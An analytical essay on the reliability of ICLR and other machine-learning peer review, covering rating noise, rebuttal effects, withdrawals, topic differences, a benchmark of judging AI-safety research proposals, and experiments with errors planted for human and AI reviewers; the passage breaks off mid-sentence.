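The number of papers that ICLR reviewed grew more than eightfold in four years. At the 54% annual growth rate of 2023 to 2025, the conference would have had about 26,400 papers to review in 2027, but it had about 14,000 more. AI writing tools are a common explanation, but Arbuzov and colleagues have no data that could test it.

If each review took three hours, as the researchers assume, the reviews posted by 6 November took 188 working years. Restoring the 2026 number of reviews per paper would take about 50 more working years and raise the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance from 58.5% to only 60.8%.

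Between 2023 and 2025, when the rating scale stayed the same, noise in the ratings rose even though reviewers of the same paper came to disagree slightly less. Noise here is the variance among one paper's ratings divided by the variance between papers. The first fell from 2.27 to 2.05, while the second fell proportionally much further, from 0.73 to 0.49. Ratings of 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0% of the total to 7.8%. By 2025, six in ten ratings were a 5 or a 6, the marks just below and just above the acceptance threshold.

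The ratings could mean that a larger share of the submissions were middling or that reviewers had become reluctant to give high marks. The difference matters to anyone who uses the accepted papers, because accepting the wrong paper does less harm than it used to if papers have become more alike in quality, whereas the conference is losing information if reviewers have stopped marking out the best work.

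All of these figures describe ICLR as a whole, and research areas may differ in their reviewers and in how much their papers vary. The model requires only the ratings as input, so one could fit it to interpretability papers alone, but the estimates would be imprecise. For the 4,833 papers of 2023, the 95% interval for the noise is 2.52 to 2.99, and for 500 papers it would be about three times as wide.

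### Why final scores show no trend

Huang fitted a very similar model to ICLR's scores from 2017 to 2025 and found no robust trend. Huang reports the share of the variation in scores that comes from the paper, which equals the correlation 1/(1 + *v*). It was 0.58 in 2017, when ICLR had only 489 submissions, and between 0.38 and 0.48 in every later year. Huang estimates from these figures that a second committee would reverse the decision on 20% to 25% of papers.

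The two analyses disagree because they use different scores. When a reviewer changes a rating, OpenReview displays only the new one, so the usual public datasets contain final scores. Arbuzov and colleagues used copies that others had saved when the reviews came out, and a few later snapshots. When they also fitted their model to final scores, their results matched Huang's almost exactly. Huang's figure for 2025 corresponds to a noise of 1.34, the same as theirs, while their first-round figure is 3.58. The correlation between two reviews of a paper thus rose from 0.22 when reviewers first submitted them to 0.43 by the end.

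A second committee would judge the papers without seeing the first one's reviews, so its agreement with the first should depend on how well independent reviewers agree. Huang warns that final scores overstate this agreement because reviewers read one another's comments before settling on them.

Huang tested this against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. With four reviewers per committee, which seems to have been the usual number, the model predicted that the committees would disagree on 21.9% of the papers that reached a decision. They disagreed on 26.6%. The correlation between two reviews would have to be between 0.13 and 0.28 for the model to reproduce that result. All five first-round estimates for ICLR fall within that range, but none of Huang's own estimates do.

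This is decent evidence that first-round scores better predict what a second committee would do, although it comes from another conference. Huang offers a different explanation, that area chairs add some randomness of their own. Including this randomness raises the predicted disagreement to 25.7%, close to the real figure. It does not explain why the simulated committees' average scores correlate at 0.67 when the real ones correlated at 0.59, because area chairs' decisions are not used to calculate those correlations. Both mismatches nearly disappear with three reviewers per committee, but the published account of the experiment does not give the number of reviewers.

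### What rebuttals do to scores

*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal et al., 2025) compares scores before and after rebuttals at ICLR 2024 and 2025. Most scores stayed the same, 81% in 2024 and 75% in 2025. Reviewers raised nearly all the others and lowered only about 1%. The most common change was from 5 to 6, which moves a rating across the acceptance threshold.

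Because many papers have similar scores, a small change in score can move a paper far in the ranking. Nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% before the rebuttals had dropped out of it afterwards. Average disagreement between a paper's reviewers fell by 9% to 10% overall, by 41% to 48% for papers that ICLR later chose for talks, and by 6% to 7% for rejected papers.

Arbuzov and colleagues found the same concentration in another way. They replaced first-round scores with final ones only for papers that ICLR later accepted. This reproduced nearly all of the extra agreement seen in the final scores, whereas doing the same for rejected papers changed little. The extra agreement therefore comes largely from reviewers raising their scores for accepted papers. It is unclear how often a raised score led to acceptance and how often a reviewer raised it because the outcome already looked settled.

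Rebuttals also changed more scores each year. Among papers that reached a decision, reviewers raised 17% of ratings in 2023 and 30% in 2025. Initial scores became worse at separating papers over the same period, so the growing effect of rebuttals may be why final scores look equally consistent throughout.

The reviewer most likely to change a score is one who scored the paper well below the others. About three in ten of the papers that stayed in the process had a single low review, at least two points below all the rest, much like the honesty paper, which scored 5, 4, 4 and 2. In 2025 such reviewers raised their score about half the time. When they did, ICLR accepted 53% of the papers, compared with 19% when they did not. Reviewers who scored a paper at least 2.5 points above the others lowered their score only one time in twenty.

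This asymmetry is worrying for anyone who relies on a paper's claims, because the lone sceptic may be the only reviewer who noticed the missing refusal counts. It can also have an innocent cause. Authors write rebuttals to defend their paper, so a reviewer who reads one fairly and learns something will usually raise the score. Arbuzov and colleagues quote figures from Louis and colleagues that are consistent with replies making a difference. In 2024 and 2025 reviewers raised 27.0% of scores when the authors had replied to the review and 2.7% when they had not. But authors are less likely to reply when they see no hope, which would account for some of the gap.

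Kargaran and colleagues also recorded whether reviewers changed their other ratings. In 2025, reviewers raised the overall score in 10,728 reviews but changed the soundness rating in only 1,325 of these, or 12%. If rebuttals worked mostly by removing doubts about the evidence, soundness ratings would probably change more often. However, soundness is rated on a coarse scale, and busy reviewers may update only the overall score because it gets the most attention.

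Kargaran and colleagues found that a reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' scores were the strongest predictors of a score change. Replies that supported a clarification with evidence did better than vague ones. Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019) had reported similar findings for ACL 2018, a language processing conference, in *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, and described the pull towards other reviewers' scores as conformity bias. ACL reviewers were much more willing to lower their scores than those at ICLR. About as many papers had a score lowered as had one raised, so letting authors reply does not always move scores almost entirely upward, as it did at ICLR.

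To estimate how much agreement conformity alone could create, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a rebuttal in which score changes depended only on the initial scores. They drew each simulated reviewer's final score from those of real reviewers who had started in a similar position. For 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26 in the simulation and to 0.33 in reality. These figures exclude withdrawn papers, which lowers them. About three fifths of the real increase in agreement could therefore have arisen without any reviewer learning anything about the paper.

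The share of accepted papers that belonged on the list fell from 61.3% to 57.7% in this exercise. By design, the simulated changes contained no new information, so they could hardly have improved the selection. Real rebuttals may improve it or make it worse, and public scores are not enough to determine which. The best direct evidence is the NeurIPS experiment, in which discussion barely brought the two committees' scores closer together.

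### Which papers authors withdraw

Authors withdrew 20.9% of the reviewed papers at ICLR 2023, 21.5% in 2024 and 25.2% in 2025. For 2026, ICLR reports 5,042 withdrawals out of 19,525 valid submissions, or 25.8%. Arbuzov and colleagues have dated copies of the 2023 record, which show that about two thirds of that year's withdrawals came within 15 days of the reviews' release, long before any decision.

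Low scores strongly predict withdrawal. The table uses the researchers' data to divide the papers reviewed in 2025 into five equal groups by average first-round score.

| First-round score, ICLR 2025 | Withdrawn by authors | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 54% | 1% |
| Second fifth | 39% | 5% |
| Middle fifth | 23% | 22% |
| Fourth fifth | 9% | 48% |
| Highest fifth | 1% | 85% |

Most authors who withdrew, then, would have had little chance of acceptance if they had stayed. Reviewers also rated withdrawn papers lower for soundness. In the data of Kargaran and colleagues for 2024 and 2025, withdrawn papers averaged 2.34, compared with 2.51 for rejected papers and 2.87 for papers accepted as posters, the usual form of acceptance.

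Some of the withdrawn papers must be good, because low scores are partly bad luck. Arbuzov and colleagues calculated how likely a paper with each pattern of scores was to be of high quality, and combined this with the share of authors who withdrew at each average score. They estimate that about 9% of the 2025 withdrawals, or 256 papers, were in the top quarter by quality, and about 28% were in the top half.

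The estimate assumes that authors looked only at their average score, but they know much more than that. Authors who realise that a reviewer has found a real error have a reason to withdraw, and those who think the reviewers misread the paper can stay and argue. If most authors behave this way, fewer than 9% of the withdrawals were top-quarter papers. But some authors withdraw good papers because they are discouraged or because another conference's deadline is close, which raises the share.

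### What withdrawal hides

A withdrawal ends the public discussion of a paper. Suppose the honesty paper had received scores of 3, 3, 3 and 2, and its authors had withdrawn it the next morning. ICLR's website would still show the reviewer's question about refusals, but the authors would never have posted the missing rows of their table. A later reader could not tell whether the steering vector made the model more honest or just more cautious, or whether the question led to the withdrawal.

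Withdrawals make it hard to count the false claims that peer review stops. When a reviewer finds a fatal flaw and the authors withdraw the paper, review has worked, but a study of ICLR's rejections alone would miss the case. Counting every withdrawal as a caught flaw would overcount, because authors also withdraw sound papers that reviewers found dull.

The acceptance rate depends on whether withdrawn papers are counted. ICLR 2026 accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4% of valid submissions but 38.9% of those that reached a decision. An author who doesn't withdraw faces odds closer to the second figure.

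Leaving out withdrawn papers can also create a false trend. Most of them have low scores, so removing them makes the remaining papers more alike and raises the estimated noise, from 3.58 to 5.08 for 2025. Huang simulated nine years of reviews in which reviewers' reliability stayed constant while the share of withdrawn papers grew from zero to 25%. In an analysis of only the remaining papers, reliability appeared to fall steadily.

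The same effect appears in Huang's results for real papers. Among papers that reached a decision, the estimated disagreement between two committees of two reviewers rose by 0.62 percentage points a year. When Huang included withdrawn papers, the rise shrank to 0.21 points a year, which could easily be due to chance. Arbuzov and colleagues include withdrawn papers in their five-year series wherever the data allow, so this problem does not explain the increase they found.

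### Where the papers go next

Rejected and withdrawn papers often reappear, but nobody has tracked them well. The fullest account is *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), for which Cortes and Lawrence searched for all 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. They found 680, of which 177 existed only as arXiv preprints and 427 had appeared at another venue, often a conference of similar standing (33 at ICML and 13 at ICLR). At least a third of the rejected papers were therefore published elsewhere. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

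*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Fan Huang, 2026) reports that 71.2% of the 24,900 submissions ICLR did not accept between 2017 and 2025 never reappeared on arXiv or in any other indexed venue. (Fan Huang is not the Huang who wrote *The Review Lottery*.) The paper calls all 24,900 rejections, but 7,474 were withdrawals.

The 71.2% also seems inconsistent with other numbers in the same paper. Fan Huang matched 27,843 of ICLR's 36,113 submissions to a record in Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, leaving 8,270 without one. Even if ICLR had accepted none of those 8,270, about two thirds of the unaccepted papers would have a record. Part of the inconsistency could arise because some records may point only to the original ICLR submission. The most recent papers had also had little time to reappear. These problems make the 71.2% weak evidence that most rejected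 work disappears.

Fan Huang also counted 280 papers that ICLR rejected in one year and accepted in a later one. Authors often change the title when they resubmit, so a search by title would miss some of these papers.

Other evidence suggests that resubmitting often works. Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) found in *An Open Review of OpenReview* that papers posted online more than three months before the ICLR deadline had better scores and higher acceptance rates than newer ones. Another conference had probably rejected many of them first. The papers may have been improved in the meantime, but they may also have come from well-known groups that post their work early.

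Sometimes a rejected paper hardly changes before another conference accepts it. In their call for a "Refutations and Critiques" track, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) describe a paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2024 and that then won a best-paper award at ICLR 2025. Its senior author said that the key contributions had not changed significantly. The paper was about how safety training affects language models, which is close to interpretability and steering research, but an award winner is not a typical resubmission.

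Criticisms do not automatically follow a paper to its next venue. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) examines papers that were resubmitted to ICLR after reviewers had flagged them for ethical concerns. Authors had a reason to make concessions while the original reviewers could still affect the decision. After a rejection, those reviewers lost their influence, and the next ones might never raise the concern. The researchers want conferences to require authors to disclose earlier flags. The question about refusals could be lost in the same way, since new reviewers might not think to ask it.

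### The 2026 leak and other gaps in the record

The scores for ICLR 2026 need special care because a bug in OpenReview exposed authors' and reviewers' names. ICLR learned of the bug on 27 November 2025, and OpenReview fixed it in about an hour. By then somebody had copied the details of more than 10,000 papers, 45% of all submissions. Overnight, a commenter posted reviewers' names on the pages of 600 papers. People with no connection to the papers harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

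ICLR also heard that people might have been exploiting the bug since 11 November, around the start of the discussion. The organisers reset the scores because they could not tell honest changes of mind from the effects of pressure. They restored the original text of the reviews too, and the new area chairs had to judge how each discussion would have ended. ICLR says that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. NeurIPS says in *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* that the leak also exposed identities at many other AI conferences.

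The restored scores are useful for studying first impressions but not for comparison with final scores from earlier years. The *iclr 2026 statistics* page on Paper Copilot, a website that archives conference data, lists an average score for accepted papers of 5.39 in 2026 and 6.43 in 2025. The lower average does not mean that ICLR accepted worse papers, because only the 2025 scores include increases after rebuttals, and ICLR changed its rating scale between the two years.

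Timing also affects the rest of the five-year series. For 2023, Arbuzov and colleagues have ratings from the week the reviews came out, and their estimate of that year's noise fell from 2.73 to 2.22 over 15 days of discussion. The 2024 and 2025 ratings date from the day of release, although some reviewers had edited theirs within the hour. The 2027 ratings come from early in the discussion, when some reviewers may already have moved their scores towards their colleagues', and leave out 492 papers that had been withdrawn by then. A second archive from the same day has ratings for 190 of those papers, and adding them lowers the 2027 noise only from 4.21 to 4.14. None of these problems looks large enough to cancel the rise since 2023, but they make the small differences between neighbouring years unreliable.

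ICLR's openness may also influence which papers it receives. In the survey *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), 28.4% of authors said they sometimes avoid conferences that publish rejected papers and their reviews. More than half of those authors said they feared that a public rejection would prejudice later reviewers. Some comments suggest that authors hold back their weaker papers especially. If so, ICLR's submissions may be somewhat better than those at conferences that keep rejections private.

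## How research area and novelty affect the verdict

ICLR's area chairs do not have to follow reviewers' scores, so two papers with the same average score can have different chances of acceptance. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined whether a paper's topic affects those chances. They collected the public scores and decisions for 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2026, and used software to sort them by title and abstract into topics, where a paper could belong to several.

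Among the 146 topics with enough papers to compare, acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% for "recognition" to 46.0% for radiance fields, a way of reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs. The overall rate was 30.4%. Part of this range comes from reviewers' scores, which averaged 4.49 for papers in the 20 least accepted topics and 5.11 for those in the 20 most accepted. The rest must come from differences in acceptance among papers with equal scores.

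### Papers with the same score

At ICLR 2026, 47 topics had enough papers with an average score near 5 to compare. The median gap in acceptance rate between pairs of these topics was 6.18 percentage points.

Much of that gap could be luck. Suppose every paper with this score had a 50% chance of acceptance at ICLR, whatever its topic. Chance alone would then produce a median gap of about 5.5 percentage points with 75 papers per topic, and about 3.9 with 150.

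The largest difference Xu and colleagues observed, which they say is not typical, was a ratio of 8 to 1. Over all six years, ICLR accepted 52.6% of the papers scoring near 5 in the five most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful. Picking the top and bottom five out of 55 topics exaggerates any difference. These topics had about 80 papers each at that score, so even if topic had no effect, chance would have given rates of roughly 39% and 20%.

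Combining the years exaggerates the difference further, because average scores changed from year to year. According to Paper Copilot, the average submission scored 5.12 in 2025 and 4.21 in 2026, after ICLR changed its scale and reset that year's scores. A 5 was therefore slightly below average in 2025 but well above average in 2026. Between those two years, the number of papers on test-time scaling, which gives a model more computation while it answers, rose from 34 to 323. A topic that grew this quickly would do well in the six-year comparison even if area chairs ignored topics.

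The researchers' joint test avoids both problems. It asks whether knowing a paper's topics improves a prediction of the decision that already uses its score and year:

log-odds of acceptance = *f*(score, year) + Σ δₖ*z*ₖ

Here *f* is a curve relating scores to acceptance, fitted separately for each year. *z*ₖ is 1 if the paper belongs to topic *k* and 0 otherwise, and δₖ is how much that topic raises or lowers the log-odds of acceptance. If topics made no difference, adding all 146 to the model would produce a test statistic of about 146. The actual value was 180.4, and a value at least that large would occur by chance 2.8% of the time.

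This is fair evidence that topic helps predict decisions even after accounting for the score, but it also suggests that the effect is usually small. The test used 48,800 papers, so if topic regularly changed a borderline paper's chances by ten percentage points or more, the statistic would have been several times larger.

Earlier studies of ICLR reached different conclusions about whether a paper's topic affects acceptance. González-Márquez and Kobak (2024), in *Learning representations of learning representations*, mapped 24,445 abstracts from 2017 to 2024, looked at where the accepted papers lay, and saw no systematic differences between subfields. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) reports acceptance rates from 10.5% to 53.3% across clusters of ICLR 2020 papers. Both can be right, because nobody would spot a difference of a few points by eye on a map, and small clusters produce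 extreme percentages by chance (8 acceptances out of 15 papers is 53.3%).

### Possible explanations, and the question of fairness

Xu and colleagues tested several simple explanations for the differences between areas, and the data supported none of them. More generous scoring in some communities could not account for most of the spread between areas, because 79% of it remained after the researchers gave every area's scores the same average and spread. Reviewers in topics with a higher bar did not report more confidence, as would be expected if they were more expert. Topics with a higher bar for soundness also had a higher bar for contribution, which doesn't fit the idea that area chairs in different fields trade one against the other. Acceptance rates should have fallen most in the fastest-growing areas if growth brought in weaker papers, but they did not.

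The researchers also included reviewers' disagreement and confidence, review length, and the number of replies in the prediction, but the joint result barely changed.

These tests are weaker than they may sound. Self-reported confidence is a poor measure of expertise, and the paper's correlation of −0.10 between confidence and the acceptance bar has a p-value of 0.63. A correlation of that size would have that p-value with about 25 topics, not the 278 in the paper's description of the test, and 25 topics are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

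None of this shows that ICLR treats any area unfairly, and Xu and colleagues do not claim that it does. Suppose the invented honesty paper and a paper on graph networks both average 5, and only the honesty paper gets in. The area chair may know that steering reviewers are strict, so that a 5 from them reflects better work, or may just find language models more exciting. The public record would look the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the area, such as scores from reviewers in both fields on the same set of papers.

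There is some evidence that the choice of reviewers matters. Xu and colleagues point to the language conference ACL, which in 2023 matched reviewers to the type of contribution a paper made. Less mainstream types of paper had previously been at a disadvantage, but that year they did slightly better than the rest. Interpretability papers often analyse an existing model without proposing a better one, so they may also depend on reviewers who value analysis.

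An area's acceptance rate can also change quickly relative to the conference average. At ICLR, the rate for graph and geometric learning went from 4.9 percentage points above the average in 2024 to 5.9 points below it in 2026.

### What is known about interpretability and steering

Nobody appears to have published the acceptance rate, withdrawal rate or average score of ICLR's interpretability papers for any year from 2024 to 2027, but there are two counts of submissions. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), a study of reviews written with ChatGPT, lists 212 papers from ICLR 2024 under "Visualization or Interpretation of Learned Representations". *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a post by root on the peer-review forum CSPaper, lists 689 submissions for 2026 under "Explainable AI", or 3.5% of the total. The area seems to have grown slightly faster than the conference, although the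 change of label makes this uncertain. Both labels also cover much more than mechanistic interpretability.

Steering has no research area of its own. The honesty paper could reasonably go under interpretability, under alignment, fairness and safety (1,512 submissions in 2026), or under foundation models (3,962). Sorting papers by keyword is not much better. In González-Márquez and Kobak's data, 356 papers have "interpretability" as a keyword but only 177 are in the interpretability class, because each paper gets a single class and rarer keywords take priority.

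The data for a proper breakdown are already public. Paper Copilot's table for ICLR 2026 lists each submission's area, status and ratings, so anyone could select the interpretability papers and compare their outcomes with those of other papers that had the same score. Finding steering papers would require searching abstracts for phrases such as "steering vector" or "activation steering", since "steering" alone would also find papers about driving. González-Márquez and Kobak's ICLR dataset, since extended to 2025, has the abstracts, scores and decisions.

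If the 689 interpretability papers submitted to ICLR 2026 fared like the average submission, ICLR accepted about 190 and authors withdrew about 180. The real acceptance rate could be several percentage points higher or lower. A breakdown of decisions on these papers would estimate it to within about 3 points, enough to reveal a substantial difference from the average. With 100 steering papers, the margin would be about 9 points, so only a very large difference would be visible.

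### New topics and new ideas

Steering large language models is a young topic, and Xu and colleagues found some evidence that ICLR accepts papers on young topics more often. They compared ten emerging topics, which had at most five papers in 2023 and grew fast afterwards, with ten established topics that had shrunk or were growing slowly. In 2026 ICLR accepted an average of 32.5% of papers in the emerging topics and 24.6% in the established ones, although median scores were almost the same, at 4.29 and 4.22.

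| Average acceptance rate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten emerging topics | 40.5% | 32.5% |
| Ten declining topics | 27.5% | 24.6% |
| All ICLR papers in the study | 32.2% | 28.5% |

The gap shrank from 13.0 points to 7.9 in a year. (The paper's text gives 16.0 for 2025, which does not match its table.) The groups also overlap. In 2026, papers on gradient descent, activation functions and bandit problems did better than papers on the average emerging topic, even though all three topics are in the declining group, while papers on language-model agents did worse than the conference as a whole.

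High acceptance rates may have helped emerging topics grow, so they don't necessarily show that reviewers reward novelty. The researchers chose these topics partly for their growth up to 2026, and authors may have moved into test-time scaling because ICLR had accepted 55.9% of the papers on it the year before. Strong research groups may also be quicker to take up a promising topic.

A new topic is also different from a new idea. The honesty paper is about a fashionable subject, but it builds its steering vector with a standard method. Another paper might introduce a completely new way to find out what a feature does, but test it on an old image classifier and be classed under a declining topic. In acceptance rates by topic, the first paper would count as new and the second as old.

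In 2022 and 2023, ICLR reviewers rated technical and empirical novelty separately, which is closer to judging the idea. Xu and colleagues analysed these ratings for 8,222 papers and found that the ratings differed between topics even among papers with the same overall score. The researchers did not report whether more novel papers had better or worse chances of acceptance at a given score, so we can't tell from their analysis whether reviewers punish new ideas. Somebody could check this with the public ratings, but a reviewer who likes a paper may well rate it highly on everything, including novelty.

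The best-known evidence that evaluators penalize novelty comes from other fields. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl randomly assigned evaluators to grant proposals at a medical school. The evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. In *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan counted a journal article as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier article had cited together. Novel articles were more likely to become very highly cited in the long run, but appeared in less prestigious journals and took longer to attract attention.

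The medical experiment is stronger evidence than the journal study, because random assignment rules out the possibility that novel proposals happened to get harsher judges. But a medical grant panel differs greatly from a machine-learning conference, where authors and reviewers expect methods to change every year. The journal study cannot separate reviewers' decisions from the choices of authors, who may send unusual work to less prestigious journals.

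The closest evidence for ICLR itself is Fan Huang's comparison of review scores with a measure of how far a paper redirected later research. The measure is high when the papers that build on a work are very different from the papers it builds on. Its correlation with review scores was at most 0.005 in either direction, and accepted and rejected papers had almost the same average. If these results are taken at face value, reviewers neither favoured nor penalised papers that would change the direction of research.

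The measure is questionable, however. It ranks an ICLR best-paper winner, on a method that became central to image generation, at only the 26th percentile because later work stayed close to earlier work. It also matched a language model's judgments of which abstracts were disruptive no better than chance. A measure with this much error would correlate weakly with review scores even if reviewers valued new ideas highly.

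On balance, a steering paper probably benefits a little from its topic while the topic is growing. Whether a new idea helps or hurts its chances of acceptance is unknown.

### Judging safety research before there are results

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how safety researchers and AI models judge proposals for work that nobody has done, which is harder than reviewing a finished paper because there are no results to look at. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions, most of which came from real proposals for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read the three proposals for each question independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

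The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart and reported strong confidence in both judgments. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. To estimate how well people do, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion. These scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time.

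The 19 AI models that the team tested scored between about 41% and 60%, where chance is 50%. The best was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but with only 92 pairs, even its result was barely distinguishable from chance. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

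In the comments on the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE*, one reader objected that the people had discussed their judgments and the models had not. The TASTE team conceded that it was more precise to say models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed their judgments. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. More time might have improved the human judgments, and more computation or a web search might have improved the models' judgments.

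The 77% describes cases in which one researcher was already sure. When Baig and colleagues included every first-round preference between proposals for the same question, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only for judgments made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and the 68% comes from just 65 comparisons. Experienced researchers can apparently recognise some clear differences between safety proposals, but their colleagues do not see most of the differences they see.

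Recordings of the discussions give some idea of why. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and in 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. Finished experiments could settle many of the disagreements about facts, which is a good reason to expect reviewers to judge papers more reliably than proposals. Results are less useful for deciding how much a question matters, and reviewers can avoid misreadings without them.

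Conference reviewers do not seem to agree much more often, even when they can see results. The noise estimate from Arbuzov and colleagues implies that two ICLR 2027 reviewers who both read the same two randomly chosen papers would prefer the same one about 56% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the TASTE proposals answered the same question and may have been closer in quality than two random papers.

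Unlike the medical evaluators, the researchers in TASTE tended to prefer novel proposals. Baig and colleagues asked five AI models which proposal in each pair was more novel, and the models' answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at between 0.36 and 0.51. Proposals that the models considered easier to complete tended to lose. Safety researchers may therefore be willing to back a new idea at the proposal stage, but the novelty ratings came from models, and somebody already had a strong opinion about each pair.

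The proposals that inspired the TASTE benchmark were about controlling untrusted models, building deliberately misaligned models to study, and supervising models more capable than their supervisors. None were about interpretability, where researchers might agree more or less often. Nobody has carried out the 135 projects, so the benchmark's correct answers are confident opinions about which research would be worth doing.

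## Which errors reviewers find and which they miss

Researchers can test whether reviewers notice mistakes by adding known errors to a paper, sending it out for review and counting how many the reviewers report. They cannot learn this from public review scores or from having a second committee review the same papers, because nobody has an independent list of each paper's errors. Most experiments with planted errors come from medicine.

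### Planted errors at a medical journal

For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee of the medical journal *BMJ* and two colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. A few found four or five, and many found none.

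Godlee's team tested whether reviewers find more weaknesses in a paper when they don't know who wrote it, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a measurable difference. One group didn't know they were in a study, and no group differed significantly from the others, so reviewers probably didn't find so few weaknesses because they took less care over a test paper.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, analysed a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and sent them all the same three papers during the study. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or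 about three in ten.

Reviewers noticed biased randomisation most often. In a randomised trial, chance is supposed to decide which patients receive the treatment, so this error can invalidate the whole result. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Most of the second group therefore either missed this serious error or did not mention it.

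*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) had reported the trial's first results. According to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes more open publishing in biology, trained reviewers found significantly more major errors than untrained ones soon after the training, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Training also made them more likely to recommend rejection. Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

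A conference paper gets three or four reviewers, who can catch errors the others miss. If each one independently found 29% of the major errors, and all errors were equally easy to find, three reviewers would find 64% between them. In practice some errors are easier to find than others, so reviewers tend to find the same ones, and the true share would be lower.

It is hard to say whether reviewers of steering papers would do better or worse than this. Clinical trials have long-established rules, and most medical reviewers know to check the randomisation. Steering research has fewer agreed controls, so a missing one is probably easier to overlook.

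### Planted errors in machine learning

Computer science has much less evidence about human reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. This is probably the same experiment that Nihar Shah dates to between 2022 and 2024 in *AI meets Peer Review*. The detection rate is far below the *BMJ*'s, but it depends heavily on which flaw was inserted, since even diligent reviewers would miss an obscure one. GPT-4, now an old language model, could identify certain flaws, so at least some were detectable from the text alone.

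Researchers have tested AI reviewers much more thoroughly than human ones. These tests don't measure what people notice, but they give some idea of which errors a patient reader could find without running experiments. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 180 errors in 15 machine-learning preprints. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a small mismatch between a number in the abstract and the same number in the text, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. With detailed instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 81% of them, including 91% of the mathematical and numerical errors but only 58% of the misreported citations. Most systems raised few false alarms.

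Two smaller models built for reviewing, one of them trained on about 79,000 real conference reviews, found less than 3% of the same errors. Learning to write like a reviewer evidently does not make a model good at checking papers, although a larger model with the same training might have done better.

Many planted errors contradict something else in the paper, which makes them easier to find than a typical flaw in a steering paper. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), for example, researchers changed a 2.25-fold speed-up to a 2.5-fold one in one place and left the original figure in the results, so a reader can find the error by comparing the two passages. The honesty paper's missing refusal counts can't be found this way, because nothing else in the paper contradicts the omission.

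Even AI reviewers have trouble noticing omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several frontier models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. In each of the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system may have scored well partly by flagging many things that were not errors.

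Flaws in the design of an experiment can also be hard to spot. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, reconstructed experiment plans from leading conference papers and made a second version of each with one flaw added. To get credit, a model had to pick the sounder plan both when it came first and when it came second. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did best, at 78% to 79%, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers had removed the pairs that models found easy, so these scores would be higher on a random set of flaws. When models chose wrongly, they sometimes praised the flawed plan for being more specific or more conventional. Human reviewers might make the same mistake, but the study did not test them.

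### What reviewers raised at NeurIPS 2021

Reviews of real papers are harder to grade than reviews of papers with planted errors, because nobody knows in advance what the reviewers should have found. While designing a checklist for reviewers, Liu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing the two committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment issue by issue. They had 2,319 public reviews of 298 papers. The number of papers equals the number that at least one committee accepted, minus the four that the chairs rejected for fatal flaws, so the sample seems to leave out the worst errors that reviewers caught.

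Grok 4.5, a language model, split the reviews and the area chairs' notes into 25,868 claims. It then compared claims about the same paper and grouped those that made the same point, even at different levels of detail. For example, it could match a complaint about testing only one task with a request for more tasks.

The reviewers of an average paper raised 27 distinct issues between them, and only one reviewer raised any given issue 81% of the time. To estimate how many more issues further reviewers would have raised, the researchers borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area:

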